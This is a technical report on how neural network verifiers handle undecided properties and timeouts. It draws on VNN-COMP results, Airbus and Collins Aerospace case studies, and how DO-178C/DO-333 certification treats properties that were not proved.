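With input splits, an engineer can read each part as a range of speeds, distances or angles. A neuron split produces parts such as "all inputs for which neuron 17 is active and neuron 40 is inactive". An engineer cannot tell directly from this precise description which flight conditions the verifier has covered.

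Using partial results depends on correct splitting, because a part that the program drops by mistake never appears in the list of open ones. Davis and colleagues proved that VERAPAK's splitting rule produces parts that cover the original region without gaps or overlapping interiors. Their proof uses exact real numbers, but the Python program rounds, so they also tested the program against the same conditions on generated inputs.

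Many tools discard partial results because their output format cannot represent them. The procedure in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) splits the region and gives the smaller parts progressively longer time limits. If it finds no violation and the proved parts do not cover the entire region, it returns "timeout" for the whole query, so proving 31 of 32 parts produces the same answer as proving none. VNN-COMP gives tool developers no reason to report partial results, since even an almost finished proof scores zero.

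Some tools keep unresolved subproblems for their own use. The method in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), for example, starts later, related queries from them. This usually saves time, but it can slow the verifier down when too many are stored.

### Conditional verification of conventional software

Verifiers for conventional programs had the same problem. In *Conditional Model Checking*, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2012) observed that a failed run often does a lot of work and then reports nothing. They changed the output from a verdict to a condition under which the program meets its specification. A complete proof gives the condition "true", and an incomplete one gives a condition that describes the part of the program already verified. A second tool can read this condition and work only on the rest.

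One of their examples is a short program with two branches. The first contains a loop that may run a million times, and the second multiplies two variables. An analysis based on logical formulas proves the first branch easily but cannot reason about the multiplication. An analysis that tracks concrete values handles the multiplication immediately but would have to step through the loop. Neither can verify the program alone, but when the first analysis passes on its condition, the second skips the loop and completes the proof.

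In the experiments, the value-tracking analysis ran for up to 100 seconds before the formula-based one took over. The pair decided 67 programs without the condition. Adding it raised the total to 75, and the analyses took 56% as long. However, seven programs that had been decided without the condition were left undecided with it, because a very large condition made the second analysis do more work.

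Most verifiers cannot take such conditions as input. *Reducer-Based Construction of Conditional Verifiers* shows how to solve this by generating a new program that contains the unverified part, which an ordinary verifier can then check. The equivalent step for a neural network is simple if the first verifier splits on inputs, because each unverified part is then an ordinary property with the same network and output condition but a smaller input region. Any verifier that accepts the original property can also accept this one. If the first verifier splits on neurons instead, the second would also have to accept conditions on hidden neurons.

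### Time limits and step limits

A limit in seconds allows different amounts of computation on different machines. The wall-clock time a program takes, from start to finish, depends on the processor, the graphics processor and what else the machine is running. CPU time adds up the time each processor core spends on the program, so a program that keeps four cores busy uses 900 seconds of CPU time in 225 seconds of wall-clock time.

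VNN-COMP takes several steps to make time limits comparable across tools. According to Ladner and colleagues, whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each property, and each team chooses one of three cloud machines of equal cost, two of which have a graphics processor. The organisers time every tool on trivial networks and adjust its limits for start-up time. Even so, König points out that a tool running on ordinary processors can check one property per core in parallel, while a tool on a graphics processor usually needs the whole device for a single property. The time per property is therefore a poor guide to how long an entire set will take.

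The alternative is to count steps, such as how many subproblems the verifier has bounded or how many times it has split a part.

| Limit | Effect of a faster machine | Does it cap the waiting time? |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | May decide more properties | Yes |
| CPU time | May decide more properties | Only for a known number of busy cores |
| Number of subproblems | Usually the same verdicts, sooner | No |
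| Depth of splitting | Usually the same verdicts, sooner | No |

A step count is more repeatable than a time limit, but it can still vary between runs. Parallel workers may take parts from the queue in a different order, and a change in rounding can push a bound across the threshold. Counts from different tools are not comparable, since one subproblem may take a quick interval pass and another hundreds of optimisation iterations. Because a step can take any amount of time, a verifier with a step limit still needs a time limit to guarantee that it stops.

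### Similar properties with different run times

Run times can differ severalfold between properties that look almost the same. In the results of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the verifier PyRAT took between 9.8 and 56.6 seconds on each of the first 16 ACAS Xu properties, while the verifier NeuralSAT took between 18.0 and 19.5 seconds. The choice of time limit can therefore reverse a comparison between tools. With a limit of 25 seconds, PyRAT would have decided 12 of the properties and NeuralSAT all 16. With a limit of 15 seconds, PyRAT would have decided five and NeuralSAT none.

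For false properties, run time also depends on luck and search order, because the verifier can stop as soon as it finds a violation. For a true property, it must prove every part of the problem. The tool in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) therefore starts with the parts it rates most likely to contain a violation. If those ratings are poor, it can get stuck in one branch and miss a violation in another, so one version also explores parts with lower ratings.

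Kaulen and colleagues tried to predict timeouts while the verifier was running. Every 10 seconds, a statistical model estimated whether the run would finish within 600 seconds. The model used features that stayed fixed during the run, such as the number of unstable neurons, and features that changed, such as the current bounds and the share of parts already proved. If the model's confidence in a timeout exceeded 99%, they stopped the run early.

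In a simulation on recorded runs of three verifiers, stopping the runs that a model predicted would time out cut total running time by 64% on average. Among runs that lasted beyond the first check, the model stopped 84% of those that would have timed out and 5% of those that would have finished. VeriNet lost 8 of its 176 decided properties on one benchmark, while several other combinations of tool and benchmark lost none. The model must be trained on full-length runs for each tool and benchmark, so it saves time only after those runs have been completed.

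The method records an early stop as "unknown", although the verifier neither finished its analysis nor reached its limit. The model's prediction of how the verifier would behave is not evidence that the property is true or false.

### Timeouts and rejected inputs

The most detailed timing data come from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, which translated neural network components and whole networks into C code and gave 912 problems to eight verifiers for C programs. Each run was limited to 900 seconds of CPU time, 15 gigabytes of memory and four cores. The verifiers are general software tools, so the proportions below do not apply to specialised ones such as α,β-CROWN. The table shows how undecided runs ended for four of the verifiers, with totals for all eight.

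| Verifier | Timeout | Out of memory | "Unknown" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2LS | 4 | 0 | 894 | 0 |
| CBMC | 0 | 80 | 0 | 340 |
| CPAChecker | 292 | 265 | 0 | 318 |
| ESBMC | 539 | 211 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight tools | 2,704 | 1,059 | 1,361 | 1,154 |

The labels on undecided runs are an unreliable record of why the runs ended. Only 43% of these runs are labelled "timeout", but more than half of all undecided runs ended close to the 900-second limit. Part of the difference comes from CBMC, which exits with an error code when it runs out of time.

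Almost a third of the undecided runs ended within seconds, in some cases for reasons recorded in the logs. 2LS returns "unknown" when a program calls a mathematical function such as the exponential or the hyperbolic tangent. CPAChecker stops with an error at a common C function for filling memory, and the error message names the setting that would enable support. In *NeuroCodeBench*, Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) reported a similar mixture for an earlier version of the benchmark, attributing about half of the "unknown" verdicts to timeouts.

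The runs that timed out stopped at different stages. ESBMC first translates a program into a logical formula, then passes it to a solver. Its memory use dropped sharply on the larger networks, probably because time ran out before the translation finished. A timeout during translation leaves no partial proof to recover.

Correct decisive verdicts in the study were spread fairly evenly over the 900 seconds, while almost all the incorrect ones came in the first few seconds. A shorter limit would therefore have lost correct verdicts and kept nearly all the incorrect ones.

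## How many properties stay undecided in practice

In VNN-COMP 2026, the winning verifier left 6% of the properties undecided and the third-placed one left 21%. The winner's undecided share ranged from zero to more than a third across individual sets of properties. Published aviation cases often end with nothing undecided, but they involve small networks and limited input regions. An applicant cannot apply any of these rates to a new network without knowing how the properties, time limits and tool settings were chosen.

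### The 2026 competition results

VNN-COMP groups its properties into sets, most of them built around one application and proposed by a research group or a company. The time limits in a set should add up to no more than six hours, so a larger set usually has a shorter limit for each property. Each of the 186 ACAS Xu properties gets 116 seconds, and each of the 1,080 properties for sentence classifiers gets 20. Ladner and colleagues report results for a regular track of 24 sets with 3,373 properties and an extended track of six sets with 245. A set enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it.

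The table covers five of the 13 tools in the regular track.

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Wrong | Undecided | Share undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 | 6.2% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 | 7.9% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 | 20.6% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 | 19.0% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 | 53.6% |

The undecided column is the total of 3,373 properties minus the decided and wrong results, so it combines timeouts, "unknown" verdicts and crashes. The wrong results include violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample. The two kinds of correct verdict add up to 3,164 decided properties in the first row and 2,679 in PyRAT's row. α,β-CROWN also decided all 245 properties in the extended track.

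Vibecheck is a new tool that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for a violation, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the extra techniques in the leading tools mostly help them find proofs.

The competition's official scores are a poor guide to how many properties a tool decides. The organisers scale points so that the best tool on each set gets 100. On the set for certified training, α,β-CROWN scored 100 even though it left 22 of the 60 properties undecided. Each wrong result also carries a 150-point penalty, so a tool that decides most properties can still score low. NeuralSAT decided 89% of the sentence-classifier properties correctly but scored 0 on that set because it also returned 86 wrong results.

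The overall shares also depend heavily on the mix of sets. Almost a third of the properties come from the sentence classifiers, which are small networks with a single hidden layer of 128 units. Without them, the undecided share rises from 6.2% to 9.1% for α,β-CROWN and from 20.6% to 28.8% for PyRAT.

α,β-CROWN left nothing undecided on 14 of the 24 sets. Five sets of image classifiers account for 190 of its 208 undecided properties. The size of the network does not explain the difference. VGGNet-16, with 138 million parameters, had none of its 18 properties undecided, while the networks in the CORA set, with about a million parameters or fewer, had 28 of 180. The VGGNet properties had an average limit of 20 minutes each, and the CORA properties had about 30 seconds.

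### When a low undecided count is misleading

An unsound tool can reach a low undecided count by reporting properties as proved when it has not proved them. SobolBox samples the network's inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if the extremes it finds satisfy the condition. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox got full marks on two sets of properties, deciding all 32 in one and all 60 in the other, although it produced no sound proofs.

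The competition can penalise a wrong "proved" verdict only if some tool finds a violating input. On a set of 200 properties for vision transformers (image classifiers with the same kind of architecture as language models), a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, and the next best tool reported 123. The proposers had already removed properties for which they could find a violation, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT's 200 proofs may all be correct, but it returned ten wrong results on two other sets. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would allow the organisers to test claims like ACT's.

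Rounding can also lead two tools to opposite verdicts that are both accepted as correct. Earlier editions of the competition accepted a violation if it broke the condition within a small tolerance. Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly in the region, and the organisers check the output by running the network in a fixed software environment. If the output breaks the condition only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that reported the violation still gets full points, but the result does not count against another tool that reported a proof.

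This rule probably explains an oddity in the results for a set of 50 properties of an adaptive cruise control system. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and PyRAT for 17 violations, which makes 51, so at least one property must have been credited as both proved and violated. A competition can tolerate that, but an applicant with the same pair of results would have to treat the property as undecided until somebody worked out which verdict applies to the deployed network.

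### Timeouts on six complete test sets

The most useful undecided rate in the 2026 report comes from data collected to build one of the competition's sets. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the set, trained six image classifiers with certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds during training to make the finished network easier to verify. He then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, without first removing easy or hard cases, and limited each image to 1,000 seconds.

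Each property is local robustness within a distance ε. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a distance of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to two steps. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs with 10 and 200 classes. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved robustness.

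| Network | Images and ε | Timeouts | Share of images | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 658 | 6.58% | 66.04% | 83.54% |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1,433 | 14.33% | 60.28% | 85.37% |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 134 | 1.34% | 35.49% | 57.19% |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 132 | 1.32% | 34.60% | 57.74% |
| CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 236 | 2.36% | 27.81% | 41.21% |
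| Wide CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 401 | 4.01% | 28.35% | 41.89% |
| All six | | 2,994 | 4.99% | | |

The timeout rate varies by a factor of eleven between networks that share a design and a training method. At ε = 2/255, widening the network raised its standard accuracy by almost two percentage points, but more than doubled the timeouts and lowered certified accuracy by almost six points. The 1,433 timeouts leave certified accuracy uncertain by more than 14 points. At ε = 8/255, widening the network barely changed the number of timeouts.

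Comparing timeout rates across values of ε does not isolate the effect of the region's size, because each network was trained for its own ε, and the two trained for 8/255 are also far less accurate. Timeout rates at 8/255 are low even though a larger ε gives looser bounds on a fixed network.

The 4.99% timeout rate also depends on what counts as a property. An image that the network misclassifies violates its robustness property, and a single run of the network can show this. The six networks classify 36,694 of the 60,000 images correctly. If all the timeouts fall on those images, the rate among them is 8.2% overall and 16.8% for the wide network at 2/255. One applicant could therefore report 4.99% and another 8.2% for the same runs, so a timeout rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

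The timed-out runs took 1,000 seconds each, or about 35 days of computing time in total, without reaching a verdict.

### Why competition rates do not carry over

The competition set built from these six networks shows how much the choice of properties can change the share left undecided. Kaulen grouped the properties by how long α,β-CROWN had taken and drew ten from each network: two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. Earlier timeouts therefore made up 30% of the 60 properties, compared with 5% of the full test sets. The competition also allowed only six minutes per property on average, and α,β-CROWN left 37% undecided.

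This makes sense for a competition, since properties that every tool decides in a second cannot distinguish good tools from poor ones. Other proposers select properties differently. The table gives the share of undecided properties in each of five sets.

| Set | How the proposers chose the properties | Limit | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | Removed those that a search could violate or a CROWN-like method easily proved | 100 s | 38.5% | 65.0% |
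| Certified training | Favoured slow runs and timeouts | 360 s on average | 36.7% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Removed those that plain CROWN proved | 100 s | 20.0% | 40.5% |
| CORA | Set a short limit to encourage fast tools | 30 s on average | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Sentence classifiers | Drew at random from a larger collection | 20 s | 0% | 3.1% |

SuperSimple, which uses basic bound propagation, proved none of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties because the proposers had filtered out the ones that suited its method. It decided only 33, all by finding a violation. On a set for malware classifiers, it decided 149 of 150. Either set alone would give a reader the wrong idea of how often basic bound propagation works.

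Other choices make the properties easier to decide than those of an industrial problem would be. The networks in the vision transformer set were given fewer layers because such networks are hard to verify. For an object detector, the main part of the original network was replaced with a much smaller one. The participants' vote can also favour sets that current tools can handle.

Some sets of verification problems are artificial. One contains older problems whose networks were rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. Another encodes logic puzzles with known answers to test the verifiers for bugs. An average that includes these sets does not give the undecided rate for any real group of networks.

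Developers can also tune their tools for each test set. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that participants chose their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public, but already knew the kinds of network involved. The developers of the verifier NNV choose its starting method for each set, while NeuralSAT's developers use the same settings throughout. The organisers' ideas for improving the competition from 2027 onward include less tuning. An applicant who runs a leading tool with its default settings on a new network may therefore see more undecided properties than the competition results suggest.

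An applicant's own properties may also be much easier than the competition's. If CROWN proves most of them in a second each, as in the Airbus case below, the undecided share could be far lower.

### ACAS Xu at 116 seconds

The competition tests the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks on the ten properties from the original *Reluplex* study. It checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 checks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT decided all of them, each reporting 139 proofs and 47 violations. NeuralSAT left three undecided.

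The widely quoted ACAS Xu timeouts are therefore out of date. In 2017, *Reluplex* took days on some of these properties and did not finish on others. The 186 include the property that *Reluplex* left undecided on four networks and the one with the very large region. Current tools decide both in under two minutes.

Some of this progress comes from hardware. PyRAT needed at least 9.8 seconds for each of the first 16 properties in 2025 and at most 2.1 seconds in 2026. Its developers had extended the tool in the meantime, but they had also switched to a machine with a graphics processor, which the earlier machine lacked.

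Without splitting, SuperSimple decided only 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu properties, leaving about half undecided. The undecided rate depends on the method as well as the year, so any citation of it needs to include both.

The three perfect results also apply only to the ten original properties. The extended track includes 50 new ACAS Xu properties written in VNN-LIB 2.0, the version of the query language that can express relations between several networks. α,β-CROWN decided all 50, but PyRAT left 10 undecided and Vibecheck left 12. Verifiers can still leave new kinds of properties undecided on networks they have handled for years.

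### The Collins Aerospace remaining-life estimator

Collins Aerospace developed a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical part, such as a bearing, will last. It takes sensor readings from several successive moments, and EASA notes that ground crews would use its output for maintenance. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) offered the network to tool developers to test whether their verifiers scale to a realistic aviation problem.

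The competition has used this set since 2022. It contains three convolutional networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, and 62 properties with an average time limit of just under six minutes. Some properties require the estimate to stay stable when a few readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move in the right direction when a reading shifts steadily, or to stay within an expected range for given inputs.

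Seven tools decided all 62 properties in 2026, proving 45 and finding violations of the other 17. These properties are easier to decide than the number of inputs suggests, partly because the stability properties let only 2 to 16 readings vary and fix the hundreds of others, so the region to check has few dimensions. Most of the properties also concern the neighbourhood of a single test point.

The verifier CORA proved all 45 true properties in this set and left the 17 false ones, 27% of the total, undecided. An applicant with only CORA's results might have wrongly guessed that the undecided properties were true but hard to prove.

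A low undecided rate on local properties can also hide how incompletely they cover the original requirement. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) started with requirements that apply to every possible input. To make them manageable, they replaced each one with a set of local properties around the test points, then combined a sound analysis with a search for violations. They left to future work the question of how closely the local set approximates the global requirement. Even if every local property is proved, the inputs between the test points remain unverified, and the undecided count does not include them.

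### Airbus's stress predictor

Airbus has tested networks that predict the stress in parts of an aircraft's structure from the loads on it. The networks stand in for a slow physical simulation, and the aim is to plan maintenance for each aircraft individually. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda et al., 2024) describes networks with 216 inputs, two hidden layers of 165 neurons and 81 outputs.

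The property is local stability. Each input may vary by 5% of its value, and every output must then stay within 5% of the original prediction, or within 1 unit if that prediction is between −10 and 10. One output outside its limits is enough to violate the property. The researchers checked it at 1,000 test points chosen to represent the operating domain, in three stages:

1. A gradient attack changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that pushes an output furthest towards its limit. It can find violations but cannot prove that none exist.
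2. CROWN bounds the outputs for the points where the attack failed.
3. A complete method translates the remaining problems into mixed-integer linear programs (linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers) and solves them exactly, with a limit of 300 seconds per point.

The study gives detailed results for two networks, one trained for 2 passes through the training data and the other for 500. The table shows how many of the 1,000 points each combination of methods left undecided and the total running time.

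| Methods | Undecided, 2 passes | Time (s) | Undecided, 500 passes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 558 | 10.7 | 552 | 11.5 |
| CROWN only | 446 | 3.3 | 471 | 3.4 |
| Attack, then CROWN | 4 | 12.7 | 23 | 13.4 |
| Complete method only | 0 | 267 | 0 | 1,091 |
| All three in order | 0 | 16.6 | 0 | 320 |

For the network trained longer, the undecided share could be 55%, 47%, 2% or zero, depending on which methods the engineers used. CROWN alone left 471 points undecided, but 448 of them were unstable, so no sound method could have proved them. The attack removed those 448, leaving 23 undecided, and the complete method proved them all.

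Those 23 points took up 307 of the 320 seconds. Removing the points that the attack or CROWN could decide, as was done for the vision transformer set, would have left only these 23. CROWN would then have left 100% of the set undecided, compared with 47% of the original sample.

Longer training increased the number of points that needed the complete method from 4 to 23, and their average solving time from about 1 second to 13. An undecided rate measured on an early version of a network may therefore underestimate the rate for the final version.

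No point reached the 300-second limit, but about 45% of the points violated the stability property. Ducoffe (2024) reports in *Robustness Verification* that most of the individual outputs were robust and about 40% caused problems. For these networks, violations are a much bigger obstacle to approval than undecided properties.

The Airbus figures predate 2025 and are for research prototypes less mature than the versions the company was preparing for use. They come from a desktop-class processor, without the graphics processors that most leading competition tools now use. The complete method would also be the first stage to become impractical on a larger network, because exact methods of this kind do not scale well, as Ducoffe notes.

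More recent work at Collins Aerospace covers the whole input space instead of test points. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a method for networks with few inputs, each with known limits. The method is to divide the input space into regions and try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where the proof fails, engineers add data and divide the region further. The undecided share changes from one round to the next, so the figure an applicant reports depends partly on when the engineers stop.

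## How certification rules treat a property that was not proved

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, does not allow a formal analysis to report a false property as proved, but it does not require the analysis to prove every true one. Failing to prove a property therefore does not by itself violate DO-333. It provides no evidence that the requirement is met, though, so the applicant has to verify the requirement another way, usually by testing.

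Aircraft manufacturers have dealt with unproved properties in conventional software since the early 2000s. Airbus engineers complete the proof by hand, run a more precise analysis or test the function instead. Much of this practice depends on engineers being able to read the code, and readability is where neural networks differ most from conventional software.

### Soundness without completeness

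Under DO-333, an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound. In the wording AbsInt quotes, a sound method "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". This definition restricts only verdicts that a property is true. A tool that returned "unknown" for every property would meet it, but would earn no certification credit.

The draft wording was slightly stricter. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who belonged to the group that wrote it, report in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* that it ended "when it may not be true". Both versions apply to the method as a whole, so they exclude a sampling tool like SobolBox, whose "proved" verdict would not count as formal evidence even for a property that happens to be true.

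Under the draft, the applicant should also justify the soundness of each method and every assumption behind the analysis, such as the limits on the input data or the behaviour of the target computer. For a neural network verifier, exact real-number arithmetic is one such assumption.

Brown and colleagues note that a model checker may be unable to determine whether a property holds if the model is too complex. They describe this as a limitation of the technique and attach no penalty to it.

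Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, explains that a formal model usually leaves out some detail, and that the draft supplement requires it to be a conservative representation, so that whatever is true of the model is also true of the real software. Analysing such a model may give pessimistic results, but never unsound ones.

Joyce's example is a system that switches electrical power on and off in response to three inputs, x, y and z. An engineer wants to simplify the model by leaving out y. One simplified model implies that after z the power stays off until the next x. That model is not conservative, because in the real system y can also turn the power on. A conservative model without y must allow the power to come on at any time after z. The engineer can still use it to prove that the power stays on after x until the next z, but not to rule out the power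 coming on without any input, which never happens in the real system. Bound propagation includes impossible behaviour in the same way when it allows two neurons to take values that never occur together.

DO-333 also lets the applicant decide how much to prove. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) quotes its statement that formal methods may partially address a few objectives or provide most of the evidence for many. Moy and Ledinot, Brown and colleagues, and Joyce do not mention a percentage of properties that may stay unproved. As they describe DO-333, each requirement needs some kind of evidence.

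### How proof and testing share coverage

When an applicant relies on tests, DO-178C requires two kinds of coverage analysis. Requirements-based coverage analysis checks that every requirement has test cases. Structural coverage analysis checks that those tests exercise the code thoroughly enough, with stricter criteria at higher software levels. If the tests never reach some of the code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

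Proof and testing are easy to combine for requirements-based coverage. *Verification coverage for combining test and proof* (2018) considers a function fully covered in this sense once engineers have tested or proved each of its specifications. If a tool proves nine of a component's ten low-level requirements and engineers test the tenth, all ten have evidence.

Structural coverage is harder to share because a proof does not execute any code. If an applicant verifies a component by formal methods alone, DO-333 replaces structural coverage with four other objectives, which Moy and Ledinot describe:

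- **Coverage of each requirement.** The proof covers every case, and the applicant justifies all its assumptions.
- **Completeness of the requirements.** The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- **Data flow.** The code contains no unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs.
- **Extraneous code.** A review finds no code that corresponds to no requirement.

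The tenth requirement in the example prevents the applicant from using this route for the component. AbsInt explains that if engineers use any low-level testing to verify a component's low-level requirements, the whole component becomes subject to test coverage analysis. They then need tests that exercise the code behind the nine proved requirements as well. According to Joyce, the drafting group concluded that it was only practical to establish a component's coverage by proof alone or by testing alone. Joyce warned that without a practical replacement for structural coverage, an applicant who uses formal methods might have to do almost as much testing as one who doesn't.

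The amount of extra testing for one unproved requirement therefore depends on the size of the component. If the component is a single function, the extra tests cover only that function, but for a large module they may cancel out most of the effort that the proofs saved. The draft had a similar fallback for the second objective. An applicant who could not demonstrate that the requirements were complete had to use structural coverage analysis.

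*Verification coverage for combining test and proof* proposes a coverage measure that applies to both tests and proofs, so engineers could combine the two on the same piece of code. The measure is based on mutation coverage, which tracks how many deliberately planted faults the verification detects.

Combining proofs with tests also weakens the proofs somewhat. A proof about one function assumes that the functions it calls behave as specified. If engineers have only tested a called function, the proof depends on those tests. AdaCore, a company that makes verification tools for the programming language Ada, therefore says in its documentation that such combinations aim only for the same level of confidence as testing alone.

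Some testing remains necessary even if every proof succeeds, because DO-178 will always require checks of the real program on the real hardware (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*). Manufacturers often develop the software and hardware together for a new aircraft, so these tests also find hardware defects.

### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus has used proofs in place of some unit tests since 2002. Unit tests check individual functions against their low-level requirements. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris (2006), in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, describe how the company introduced this method, called unit proof, for a critical application on the A380. Moy and Ledinot report that Airbus later replaced some tests with proofs for the A400M and the A350 as well.

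The tool was Caveat, from CEA, which also developed PyRAT. An engineer wrote each function's low-level requirements as logical formulas about its inputs and outputs, then wrote the function in C. Caveat calculated what had to be true for the function to meet its requirements and tried to prove it.

Caveat often needed help to finish a proof. Souyris and colleagues explain that an engineer could transform the remaining formula step by step until it reduced to "true" or it became clear why it could not. The engineer chose the steps, but the tool controlled each one and allowed no invalid steps, so the result was still a proof.

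According to Correnson (2017), in *From 80% to 99%*, Caveat was proving 96% of its goals automatically at Airbus by 2010. Engineers handled the rest, less than 4%, with recorded interactive proofs. An applicant cannot cite these figures as a precedent for leaving 4% of properties undecided, because they measure how much the tool proved without help, not how many properties Airbus left open in a submitted program.

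Correnson also describes how Airbus replaced Caveat with a newer tool, the WP component of CEA's Frama-C platform. In an early trial on four functions, WP produced a total of 102 conditions to prove for three of them. The tool and an automatic solver proved 51, engineers proved 47 with the proof assistant Coq, and four remained unproved. WP timed out on the fourth function before producing any conditions, because the code had too many tests in sequence. Caveat had already been used on this kind of software for years, so the unproved conditions and the timeout were due more to the new tool than to the programs.

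CEA then worked through the failures one at a time. The table summarises the results that Correnson gives for 15 modules of Airbus code.

| Year and method | Lowest share proved in any module | Modules proved completely |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, automatic | 35% | 1 |
| 2014, automatic | 81% | 6 |
| 2016, automatic | 90% | 9 |
| 2016, with interactive proof | 95% | 13 |

The module that started at 35% reached 95% in 2014 and 100% in 2016. Most of the improvements were changes to how the tool simplified formulas before passing them to the solver. Two modules still had open conditions after interactive proof, at 99% and 95%.

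In Airbus's later process, engineers test the functions they cannot prove correct. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) describes a configuration file that assigns every function to either proof or testing. Engineers test each function in the second group to the structural coverage criterion for its software level. A function's requirements stay the same when it moves between groups, because the same formal text generates both the proof conditions and the checks used in the tests.

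Brahmi and colleagues estimated that, on two medium-sized projects, unit proof could verify about 90% of the implementation and that about 90% of the proofs were automatic. Testing covered assembly code and less standard C. Under this process, any function with an unproved requirement must be tested.

Dassault Aviation tried a different combination on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. Moy and Ledinot describe a few hundred conditions, mostly limits on the range of a value, that had to hold even for abnormal inputs. One sound analyser proved about 85% of them, and a second, using a different technique, proved the rest. Setting up the analysis took one person about a month, partly because experts had to add intermediate conditions for some numerical functions. Other engineers could then repeat the analysis for each software release.

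The certification precedent is narrower than this industrial experience suggests. Airbus obtained credit for Caveat under the older DO-178B, which mentioned formal methods only as an alternative that the applicant had to justify. Joyce notes that persuading the authorities was apparently not trivial. Airbus had to show that its set of properties was complete, as Souyris and colleagues explain, and that the compiler preserved what had been proved about the source code. Moy wrote in *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (2017) that five years after DO-333 was adopted, no certification project had acknowledged using it.

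### Alarms from static analysers

A sound static analyser is closer to a neural network verifier than Caveat is, because it computes an approximation that includes all real behaviours and some impossible ones. Astrée, which Souyris and Delmas tested at Airbus in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, checks C programs for run-time errors, such as division by zero or a number too large for its variable. It raises an alarm wherever its approximation allows such an error. The alarm is false if only impossible behaviours could cause the error. An alarm therefore corresponds to an "unknown" verdict, even though it reads like a report of a fault.

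*Automatic Qualification of Abstract Interpretation-based Static Analysis Tools* (Ferdinand and Kästner, 2013) lists Polyspace among the sound analysers. Polyspace marks an operation green if it has proved the operation safe, red if it has found a definite error and orange if it could prove neither. An orange operation needs the same kind of investigation as an Astrée alarm.

Souyris and Delmas require engineers to resolve every alarm, either by removing it with a more precise analysis or by proving that the error is impossible in the program's real environment. One reason is that an alarm can hide others. Suppose X is a whole number between 0 and 10, and the program computes Y = 1/X and then Z = 1/X. Astrée reports only the first division, because the rest of the analysis treats X as at least 1, as if the program had stopped when X was 0. An engineer who ignored the first alarm would never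 see the second problem. Neural network properties do not usually hide each other this way, because the verifier checks each one separately.

The test program had about 200,000 lines of code and more than 10,000 global variables, and each complete analysis took around six hours. The first analysis produced 467 alarms. Adjusting its options reduced them to 327.

Many of the remaining alarms concerned a function that interpolates between values in a table. Its last line divides by the difference between the table entries at positions G2 and R3, and Astrée flagged a possible division by zero. Engineers traced the values backwards through the code and found that G2 was always R3 + 1 and that each table entry exceeded the previous one by more than 1, so the difference could never be zero.

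Astrée had lost the connection between the two positions, much as interval propagation loses the connection between two neurons that depend on the same input. The engineers added an instruction that made Astrée analyse each possible value of R3 separately, much as a neural network verifier splits a region. Errors from this function had spread to the code that used its results, so removing them cut the total number of alarms from 327 to 11.

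One of the remaining alarms was genuine. The program added two constants and stored the result, 3,090,427,953, in a variable that holds at most 2,147,483,647. Most compilers handle this as the programmer intended, but the C standard leaves the behaviour to the compiler. Writing the first constant differently would fix the problem. The engineers eventually eliminated all the false alarms.

The engineers using Astrée preferred rerunning the analysis to relying on written explanations. Souyris and Delmas warn that deciding by hand whether an alarm is false is slow and error-prone, and Cousot (2007) calls manual inspection of the code extremely costly. Telling Astrée where to split the analysis is less risky than writing a justification, because Astrée checks the result itself, and if the engineer chooses a poor place to split, the alarm remains.

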